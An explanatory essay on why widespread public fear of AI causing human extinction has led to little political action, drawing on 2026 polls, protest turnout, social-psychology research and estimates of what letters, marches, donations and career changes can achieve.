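About 6 in 10 voters in the congressional elections of 3 November said AI would do more to hurt society than help it, and about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote. These figures come from the AP Voter Poll, a survey of roughly 100,000 voters, as reported in Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026), which connects the anxiety with lost jobs and the danger of a financial bubble. Probably far fewer than a quarter voted mainly on extinction.

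Most people put other issues ahead of AI. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters chose the economy as their top issue and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, which leaves roughly 3 in 10 for everything else. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026), the cost of living, democratic norms and immigration together accounted for 87% of registered voters' top issues, leaving 13% for everything else.

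Voters cared more about the data centres that house AI. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42% said that limiting data-centre construction was very important or the most important issue. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) found in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* that 61% of voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, while 8% liked them. In Gallup's October survey, 30% of voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, about level with climate change, which came last of 11 issues at 29%, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led the list.

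In April, 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues. For inflation and the cost of living, the figure was 93%.

### How many people have acted

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, puts the turnout at around 300 and quotes Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, as saying, "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last." PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind in June 2025 drew about 60 people, so turnout grew roughly fivefold in eight months, though from a small base.

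Far more people say they expect a catastrophe than joined the march. If Britain is close to the 11% average outside the United States in Politico's September poll, about 6 million British adults think it almost certain that AI will destroy humanity. That is about 20,000 for each person who marched. The comparison is a little unfair because the march took place seven months before the poll, and most people never join marches.

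Signing a statement takes much less effort. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published one calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it was safe and strong public support for it. More than 100,000 people signed. Letters to legislators are harder to count because congressional offices don't publish how many they get on each subject. Evidence about donations is mostly anecdotal. For example, Palisade Research received a handful in September.

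People who fear AI don't seem to avoid it. SmarterArticles cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. These views can be consistent, although the blog treats them as a contradiction. Coxon himself said that current models posed no risk of extinction, and one person who cancels a subscription hardly affects what OpenAI builds next.

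### Whether attention lasted

Most views of Coxon's post came within about a day, and attention on social media usually passes quickly. In 2019 Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reported that a popular hashtag stayed among Twitter's top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. If interest in extinction from AI rose to ten times its usual level in September and the excess then halved every week, interest would be about 4% above normal after eight weeks.

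AI was still in the news after eight weeks, largely because of new events. METR's report on Anthropic came out on 5 November, and the frightened forecasts and the *New York Times* article on preparing for AI emergencies followed. Researchers would need search and page-view figures for the quieter weeks of October to find out whether the September alarm would have lasted without these events. The record jump in views of the Wikipedia article doesn't show how many people were reading it a month later.

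Earlier warnings had little visible effect on what people searched for. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the pause letter and the statement on extinction in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

The economist Anthony Downs described a common pattern in a 1972 essay on the *issue-attention cycle*. At first, only specialists care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving it. They gradually realise the drawbacks of a solution, lose interest and move on to another problem, after which the first gets occasional bursts of attention. September 2026 looks like the alarm stage, and Cruz's objection that China would not join a pause is an example of people realising the drawbacks.

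Downs thought attention was most likely to fade if a problem hurt only a minority, had causes that benefited many people and was no longer exciting. Human extinction would hurt everyone and is a dramatic subject, but it hasn't happened, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. His theory is hard to test because he gave no timetable. Attention to AI has risen several times since 2023, so September may have been only one of its peaks.

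Even short-lived attention can have lasting results. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and the US government created the Environmental Protection Agency that December. The agency remained after public interest declined.

### Waiting for someone else to react

In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had male students at Columbia University fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke within six minutes. Only one in ten reported it when sitting with two actors who ignored it. In groups of three real participants, somebody reported it 38% of the time. If each member had been as likely to report it as a student on his own, the figure would have been 98% (1 − 0.25³).

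Students who stayed in the room generally decided the smoke was something harmless, such as steam. Each tried to look calm while he worked out what was happening, and the others took his calm as evidence that nothing was wrong.

Yudkowsky opened "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" with this experiment. He argued that a fire alarm not only informs people about a fire but also lets them leave without looking foolish, because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. He expected no such signal before AI could do most mental work, because respected researchers would still be saying that such AI was decades away. Katja Grace of AI Impacts objected in 2021 that people often act on much weaker signals, and that public statements or visible action by others can partly replace an alarm.

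If Yudkowsky is right, people should become much more willing to act once others are visibly alarmed. September was a rough test of this, because respected insiders said publicly that they were afraid. People then talked about extinction far more, as the theory predicts. But the priority people gave AI in Gallup's poll hardly changed. Fear of looking foolish doesn't explain this well, since friends and colleagues don't hear what someone tells a pollster. The theory could still be right if other people's calm had already persuaded respondents that there was no danger.

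Later research supports a weaker version of the original finding. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues, with more than 7,700 participants, confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present, but found a smaller effect in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and someone was more likely to help when more bystanders were present. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with warnings about AI.

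### Misjudging what other people think

*Pluralistic ignorance* means most people in a group privately hold one view but wrongly think most of the others hold a different one. In a well-known example published in 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they and the average student were with campus drinking habits. On an 11-point scale, students rated their own comfort at about 5.3 on average and the average student's at about 7.

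Researchers have found similar errors about climate change. In a 2022 study by Gregg Sparkman and colleagues, 66% to 80% of Americans supported various major climate policies but guessed that only 37% to 43% did. The result is robust, but part of the gap may arise because people who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess towards the middle, and so underestimate large majorities on almost any subject.

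Applied to AI, the theory predicts that worried people will keep quiet because they think their worry is unusual. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) says that many do. He works for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and wants people to tell friends and colleagues about their concerns. He also believes that automated accounts on X are making unrestricted AI development look more popular than it is. His account is plausible, but his evidence that most people want slower development doesn't show that they misjudge each other's views. To test that, pollsters would have to ask people what they think about AI and how many others they think agree.

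Pluralistic ignorance may have been more common inside the AI companies. If executives hid their fear in public, as Coxon wrote, a worried employee could easily have felt alone. That would help explain why current researchers spoke up so quickly after Hubinger did. Pluralistic ignorance explains the public's inaction since September less well, because news outlets widely reported that most Americans saw at least a moderate risk.

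### Fear without a remedy

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model of how people respond to a frightening message. They first consider how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they form *efficacy beliefs* about whether an available action would work and whether they are able to take it. People with strong efficacy beliefs try to reduce the danger, while those with weak ones try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

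A 1965 experiment by Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones shows that a practical step matters. They gave Yale students frightening information about tetanus. Of the students who also got a map showing the health centre and a suggestion to work out when they could go, 28% got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those who got only the frightening information. Nobody got vaccinated in a group that received the practical advice without the frightening information. The groups had only about 30 students each, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

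The model has held up in part. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples and found that frightening messages had a modest effect on average, and a larger one when they included reassurance about what people could do. Messages without such reassurance usually worked too, though less well, so the evidence doesn't show that fear without a remedy generally backfires. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues found six studies that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. In those studies, fear changed what people did only when efficacy was high.

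Witte's model seems to fit AI well. Someone who thinks that a handful of companies and two governments will decide humanity's future may see nothing useful to do. The model would therefore predict Jain's finding that nearly all the voters who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues, but so would other theories. A fair test would vary both the strength of the warning and whether it came with a concrete step and evidence that the step could help, then count how many people took the step. Most experiments on AI messages have varied only the warning. Tetanus is also a much easier case than AI, because vaccination protects people whatever anyone else does.

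### A limited pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber has argued that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so concern about one danger leaves less for others. She drew on research with farmers in Argentina, who tended to worry less about one kind of risk when they grew more worried about another. On this theory, the Iran war and rising prices should have made Americans less concerned about AI.

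The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers test the idea on a large scale. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found that worry about climate change had not fallen. Matthew Sisco and colleagues later found better evidence for a limited pool of attention than for a limited pool of worry. People talked less about climate change during the pandemic without necessarily worrying less.

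With AI, too, other problems seem to have limited how much attention people paid without making them less concerned. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In November, despite the war and inflation, 6 in 10 voters still thought AI would do more to hurt society than help it. Gallup's question can't show whether worry is limited, because most people give only one answer, so AI would rank low even if worry were unlimited.

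### Denial

The sociologist Kari Norgaard developed her account of socially organised denial during the unusually warm winter of 2000–01 in a Norwegian town she called Bygdaby. Snow came late, the ski area had to make its own, and the lake ice was too thin for fishing. People knew about climate change and sometimes mentioned it, but it hardly affected local politics or everyday plans. Norgaard concluded from interviews and months of observation that the subject made people feel afraid and helpless, and guilty about Norway's oil wealth. Without ever agreeing to, they had learned to joke about climate change or talk about something else.

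If Norgaard's account applies to AI, people who know about the danger will find it awkward to mention, especially where many of them earn money from the technology. The Detroit counsellor whose friends thought she was "the weird friend" illustrates this. But in the same week, people raised the subject at a Bible study and a children's field hockey match, so the taboo can't have been very strong. Norgaard's work is careful, but it covers one town and has no comparison group. Critics can also call almost any inaction denial, even when people simply disagree with the warnings. No comparable fieldwork on AI seems to exist.

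Trippenbach and colleagues suggest a more individual form of denial, in which reminders of death make people defensive and lead them to dismiss the warning. The theory behind this, *terror management theory*, has had trouble with replication. In a project published in 2022, 21 laboratories with about 2,200 participants failed to reproduce one of its best-known effects, that thinking about death makes people defend their country more strongly against criticism.

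History gives another reason to doubt that extinction is too frightening to campaign on. In June 1982, about a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the nuclear arms race. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover. That is a good point, but it implies that the lack of a familiar example is the main obstacle and that fear of death matters less.

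### Nearer problems and shallow beliefs

Two simpler explanations don't depend on any special psychology. Some people who call extinction likely have hardly thought about it, so they may hold little belief to act on. Others have thought about it and reasonably put nearer problems first, such as paying for this month's fuel. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), based on surveys in 107 countries, found that people's daily experiences and perceptions shaped national concerns more than outside indicators did.

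A vote can also hide how much someone cares about AI. Suppose a voter rates the importance of AI at 10 and of prices at 6, and thinks the candidates differ by 1 point on AI and 5 on prices. Multiplying importance by difference gives 10 for AI and 30 for prices, so she votes on prices even though she considers AI more important. Many Americans do see little reason to prefer either party on AI. In July, 51% told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

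This explains the election results better than it explains Gallup's 1%, because Gallup asks what matters most to the country, not what a vote could change. Shallow belief or distance in time explains that figure better. Nearer problems also don't explain why someone convinced that AI will probably kill their children within ten years would fail to act. Such a person might still reasonably doubt that one more marcher would make a difference, which is a version of what the economist Mancur Olson called the problem of collective action.

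Many Americans have acted on AI when the problem was local. Between May 2024 and March 2025, the research project Data Center Watch counted 142 activist groups opposing data centres in 24 states. The groups fear higher electricity bills, noise and heavy use of water, and they can usually name the site, the date of the planning meeting and the officials who will decide.

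## What one person's action can achieve

People who fear extinction from AI have no obvious equivalent of the planning meeting where someone can object to a data centre, so advocates have published lists of things they can do. In November 2026 Wiblin offered seven projects for people who can't work on AI safety full-time, and told readers to pick one and start that week. His list begins with sharing concerns with friends, family and colleagues, speaking out on social media, and writing to, calling and visiting elected representatives.

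Alexander had given his readers a similar list in September, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. That list also included joining PauseAI, pledging to march on Washington, donating, voting for candidates with good AI policies, and changing career. He called it boring boilerplate and said he was still looking for a good answer.

Wiblin thinks the public could have more influence than the AI companies. He argues that most people already want AI to develop more slowly, but politicians don't see it as a priority for voters. If it became one, the US government could stop the race fairly easily, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips from a handful of factories. He also thinks politicians are especially afraid of being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. A letter could therefore have some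 effect even on a legislator who disagrees with it.

The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn is much more pessimistic. *How can average people contribute to AI safety* quotes him writing that most people are "acutely aware of AI but powerless", and that only AI company employees and some people in government and the military have any influence. Both men could be right, since ten million people can have a large effect together even if each has almost none.

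### One person's share

Suppose that ten million people each work for a few hours and together lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. The average reduction per person is 0.01 ÷ 10,000,000, or one in a billion. With 8.2 billion people alive, each person saves about eight lives in expectation.

The same work lowers a person's own risk of dying by only one in a billion. US government agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules, and a billionth of that is about one cent. A completely selfish person would therefore not take part, even if they were sure the campaign would work.

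Olson explained this collective action problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign prevents extinction, everybody survives, including people who did nothing, so each person has a reason to let others do the work. Olson argued that large groups usually fail to act on a shared interest unless members get something extra for taking part, such as insurance from a trade union. Small groups do better because each member gains enough to make the effort worthwhile. This fits the success of people who oppose data centres near their homes. It also fits the AI industry, where a few firms each have billions at stake and can easily pay for lobbyists.

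Olson's argument is much weaker if people care about strangers even slightly. Someone who would pay only $10 to save a stranger's life should value eight expected lives at about $80, enough to justify an evening of writing letters. But the one percentage point is invented, and it is harder to say whether the letters would have any such effect. If the real figure were a thousand times smaller, each person's share would be about 0.008 expected lives.

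The average can also differ greatly from what one additional person adds. The table uses the same invented campaign but changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Reduction in extinction risk from one more person | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes equally | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| Each newcomer adds less than the last, and ten million have joined | 0.5 in a billion | 4 |
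| The same, but only 100,000 have joined | 5 in a billion | 41 |
| Nothing happens until ten million join, and any total up to 20 million is equally likely | 0.5 in a billion | 4 |
| Nothing happens until ten million join, and the total will almost certainly be near five million | 0.000015 in a billion | 0.0001 |
| The campaign has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one point and a 40% chance of raising it by one point | 0.2 in a billion | 1.6 |

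The second and third rows assume that the total effect grows with the square root of the number of people. In the fifth row, the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one million.

Joining a campaign can still be worthwhile even if it needs a certain number of people to succeed. One person is very unlikely to be the one who brings it to that threshold, but would make an enormous difference if they did. Joining becomes almost worthless only when people can be confident that the campaign will fall far short of the threshold or pass it easily without them.

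MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, will hold its march on Washington only if 100,000 people sign up, according to Astral Codex Ten. The condition is meant to reassure people who fear that too few others will join. Economists call such a pledge an *assurance contract*. It protects people from travelling to a march that nobody else attends, but they can still leave the signing to others.

The last row in the table is the most worrying. If a campaign is as likely to do harm as good, its expected effect is zero however many people join, so choosing what to ask for matters at least as much as campaigning hard for it.

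### An hour for talking or posting

Talking to people has little downside beyond some awkwardness. Wiblin suggests sending information to friends who are starting to worry and telling people how one's thinking has changed. He argues that people decide which opinions are sensible partly by listening to people they trust.

The closest large experiment was about voting. During the 2010 US congressional elections, Robert Bond and colleagues showed about 60 million Facebook users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had already voted. They estimated that the reminder produced about 340,000 extra votes, mostly through its influence on users' friends. That is roughly one vote for every 180 people who saw it. Persuading someone to care about AI more than prices is probably harder than getting them to vote.

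A few conversations or books matter much more than averages like this suggest. Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book persuaded Congressman Greg Casar that AI could cause extinction. Casar has since introduced the House version of Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI. According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026), the bill would pause work on systems whose training takes more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process exists, and ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. It is still in committee.

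The case for posting online is weaker. Wiblin wants ordinary people to post often enough to counter the automated accounts he complains about. In a 2015 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that works with legislators' offices, most staff said that fewer than 30 similar comments on a post could get their attention. That is encouraging, but staff were describing their own behaviour, and comments they notice may not change a legislator's vote. If staff suspect that most political accounts are automated, they may also ignore comments from real people.

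### An hour for writing to a legislator

There is better evidence that contacting legislators works. In a 2009 study, the political scientist Daniel Bergan worked with advocacy groups in New Hampshire that wanted to ban smoking in workplaces. Their supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators, who were then about 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the ban than the others. In 2015, Bergan and Richard Cole reported that phone calls from constituents made Michigan legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support a bill against school bullying.

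However, Adam Zelizer and colleagues ran four experiments in two state legislatures and found no clear effect from lobbying by advocacy groups. The earlier bills were also modest and received little national attention. A member of Congress deciding on a pause in AI development will hear from party leaders, donors and some of the richest companies in the world, so one more email will probably have less influence.

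Letters may also help by telling legislators what voters think. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's House members the results from their own districts. Those members were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wanted. This supports Wiblin's idea that politicians respond to public opinion once they know about it, but one letter is poor evidence of what a district thinks.

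In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to have 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a strong AI bill would need 4 Republican senators even if every Democrat supported it. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans. A constituent of an undecided Republican therefore has more influence than a constituent of Casar, who needs no persuading.

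Wiblin thinks more modest measures could pass sooner, including better protecting AI models from theft and perhaps protecting whistleblowers. A letter that asks for one of these gives a legislator something specific to do. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes a British parliamentarian who interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

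### ControlAI's record

García Martínez works for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. It probably has the best-documented results of any group in this area. Its staff brief British parliamentarians and ask them to sign a statement that calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems and mentions the risk of extinction. Parliamentary staff and MPs warned at the start that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

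lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 125 politicians had signed up to support ControlAI's campaign by 5 May 2026, 93 of them in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About half of the undecided politicians who met ControlAI later signed. The article compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and concludes that it was among the fastest and cheapest. Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win 246 supporters.

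Members of a group that some ControlAI staff founded wrote the comparison, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. The campaign also looks better than it should in some details. For example, the article counts 16 months from December 2024, but García Martínez says she began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024, which makes it about 20 months.

García Martínez writes that after the first 40 to 50 signatures, support began to spread as members introduced colleagues. If so, the early signatures also helped bring in later ones. But the published totals don't show growth continuing to speed up. ControlAI gained roughly seven signatures a month until it passed 100 around December 2025, then only about five a month until May. In late July, Fortune (2026) still put the total at "more than 125". Growth may have slowed because the people who were easiest to persuade had already signed.

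ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, and lgonza credits these with 5 to 10 of the signatures, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. At five minutes each, that is about 80 to 170 hours of volunteers' time per signature. The three or so staff who did the briefings spent roughly 65 hours per signature. The emails may have achieved more than this, since García Martínez thinks they also made meetings easier to get.

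No law has followed yet. Supporters have secured two debates in the House of Lords and proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI also wrote a bill against superintelligence, which Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reports that the government considers existing rules sufficient.

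Friends of the Earth began its Big Ask campaign in 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and Britain passed the world's first binding national climate law three and a half years after the campaign began. The letters may have contributed to the law, but most politicians already accepted that climate change was real.

### Marches and boycotts

Joining a march takes most of a day, and the best evidence that marches can work comes from the Tea Party, an American movement against taxes and government spending that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared places where it rained that day with similar places that stayed dry. Rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics, so the comparison comes close to an experiment. They estimated that each additional protester won the Republicans between 7 and 14 extra votes in the 2010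 elections.

If AI marches worked as well as the Tea Party's, 300 marchers would shift between 2,100 and 4,200 votes. That seems optimistic, because Tea Party supporters had a major party to vote for and sympathetic television coverage, while people who fear AI disagree about which party to support.

Turnout at London's AI protests hasn't grown much. In February organisers counted 500 people over the whole day, though fewer were there at any one time, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. In November, after Coxon's warning and METR's report, Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* still reported only "hundreds". But more people have volunteered. PauseAI's weekly sign-ups rose from about 100 to 681 in the week of Coxon's post, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. The news probably prompted most of them to sign up, but they could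 do so only because people had already set up an organisation.

In August 2025, *TIME* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter from PauseAI accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise to be open about safety testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments. A protest over the same issue two months earlier had drawn about 60 people, so a small group can get politicians' attention if its complaint is specific and easy to check.

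Disruptive protest is riskier. Members of Pull the Plug, which helped to organise the February march, have interrupted technology industry events. Matthew Feinberg and colleagues found in experiments published in 2020 that extreme tactics, such as blocking roads, reduced public support for a movement. But Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed Britons before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway, and found that people who had become more aware of the group were more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. Disruptive protest may therefore reduce support for the protesters' own group while increasing support for moderate groups with similar aims.

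Violence seems much worse for a cause than peaceful protest. Omar Wasow found that peaceful civil rights protests in the 1960s increased support for the Democrats among nearby white voters, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans. People who want AI companies restrained have both a practical and a moral reason to reject attacks like the one on Altman's home.

People who boycott a product give up whatever they would have gained from it. If a million people cancelled a $20 monthly chatbot subscription, the company would lose $240 million a year, which is only 1% of the cost of a $24 billion data centre project. Many of those people would also move to a rival that is trying to build the same kind of AI.

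Boycotts can still work through bad publicity. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts that American newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005, and found that the target made some concession in roughly a third of cases. Boycotts that never made the news are missing from his sample, so the true success rate is probably lower. A boycott that demands something a company can do cheaply, such as publishing its safety tests, has a better chance than one that demands an end to its main business.

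### Some money

Someone with $100 and a few minutes can give to a fund whose staff choose projects. The 2025 *Donation guide* recommends this for people with less than an hour and suggests that those with more time look for projects themselves.

According to *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, small donors can still help even though billionaires already fund AI safety, for example by supporting urgent projects, organisations that need to be independent of a large funder, and political campaigns. US law limits what one person can give a federal candidate to $3,500 per election, so a billionaire can't replace a thousand small donors by giving the candidate more.

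Alex Bores's campaign shows the risks. He wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in 2026. In the June *EMERGENCY EPISODE*, Shapira urged people to vote for Bores and donate immediately. His guest, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, argued that a win would show other politicians that they could stand up to AI companies and survive. Bores lost the primary. The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* reports that industry groups spent more than $8 million against him.

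The defeat may have frightened other politicians whom a victory would have encouraged. Donating was not necessarily a mistake, because polls had the race nearly level. The industry's money also had limits. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest networks of AI political groups spent $50.7 million in the primaries, then largely stopped once it was clear how unpopular data centres and AI were.

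In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become rich when their employers sell shares to the public, and to spend some of the money on AI safety. He fears that too much of it will go to a handful of advocacy groups in Washington and provoke their opponents. If he is right about how much money is coming, another $100 for those groups will soon achieve very little, and small donors would do better to fund work that rich donors can't or won't pay for.

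### A career

Changing jobs commits thousands of hours, so it can achieve far more than writing a letter but can also waste far more time. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* lists paths such as technical research, policy, computer security, advocacy and grant-making, not all of which require programming. García Martínez cites a 2025 estimate that American AI policy had three researchers for every advocate.

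The value of taking a job depends on who would have taken it otherwise. If the next candidate would have done the work 90% as well, the person hired adds only a tenth of the work's value, plus whatever good the other candidate does elsewhere. New organisations can reduce this problem by creating more jobs. Astral Codex Ten reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is founding an institute that hopes to employ 10 to 30 mathematicians on AI safety by January 2027 and up to 100 by September 2027.

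80,000 Hours says it has supported over 1,000 people in moving into work on AI risk. This self-reported figure counts people who changed jobs, including some who would have done so without help, and doesn't show how much any of them reduced the risk. Some of them work at leading AI companies, which Elmore would count as harm.

People in the industry can refuse to help. According to Mowshowitz, Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Google can hire someone else, so a single resignation usually only delays the work, unless it attracts as much attention as Coxon's.

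Employees have more power when they act together. In 2018, thousands of Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, but other companies took over the work. Staff at several AI companies are now organising across the industry, which makes sense if the aim is to slow down all the companies.

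### The case against asking individuals to act

Critics of personal climate action often point to the oil company BP, which popularised the idea of a personal "carbon footprint" in the 2000s, drawing attention to its customers' choices. AI companies could similarly benefit if worried people cancelled a subscription and felt they had done their part. In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could choose a gentler policy that encouraged households to use green energy. The effect weakened when people learned how little the gentler policy would achieve.

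This is a good objection to boycotts and to the idea that preparing one's own household contributes to everyone's safety, but a poor objection to contacting legislators, because someone who asks for binding rules is trying to put the responsibility on companies and governments.

Public pressure can also produce bad law. In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed the Great American AI Act, which would have turned the most ambitious state rules for advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws. Leicht treats it as a serious attempt at compromise. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) reports that unions and consumer groups opposed it because states were the only governments protecting people from AI. Legislators on either side could cite a thousand letters saying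 "regulate AI" as support. Letter-writers can reduce this risk by naming the bill or measure they want.

Rules in one country may also help companies elsewhere. Wiblin thinks even a middle-sized country could change the debate by declaring recursive self-improvement a national emergency. That is possible, but no country has tried it. A British campaigner therefore has a stronger case for an international agreement than for Britain stopping alone.

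Other critics think the time would do more good elsewhere. A congressional candidate who wrote the *New Republic* article says voters asked about AI at every event in the first week of the campaign, often because they feared for their children or wanted to protect elderly parents from scams. Volunteers can see whether they have helped with problems like these. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull the Plug, told Transformer that people don't have to choose between present and future dangers. Some rules, such as mandatory reporting of serious incidents, do help with both, but a person with one free evening still has to choose what to work on.

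Donors can compare giving to AI risk with giving to global health. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its best programmes, such as malaria prevention, save a life for roughly $5,000. At that rate, a billion dollars would save about 200,000 people. A billion dollars spent on AI risk would save as many of today's 8.2 billion people, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 41,000. Someone who thinks the danger is real and that money can reduce it could easily believe it would do that much. But GiveWell can point to trials in which fewer children died, while nobody has measured how much any donation lowers the chance of extinction.
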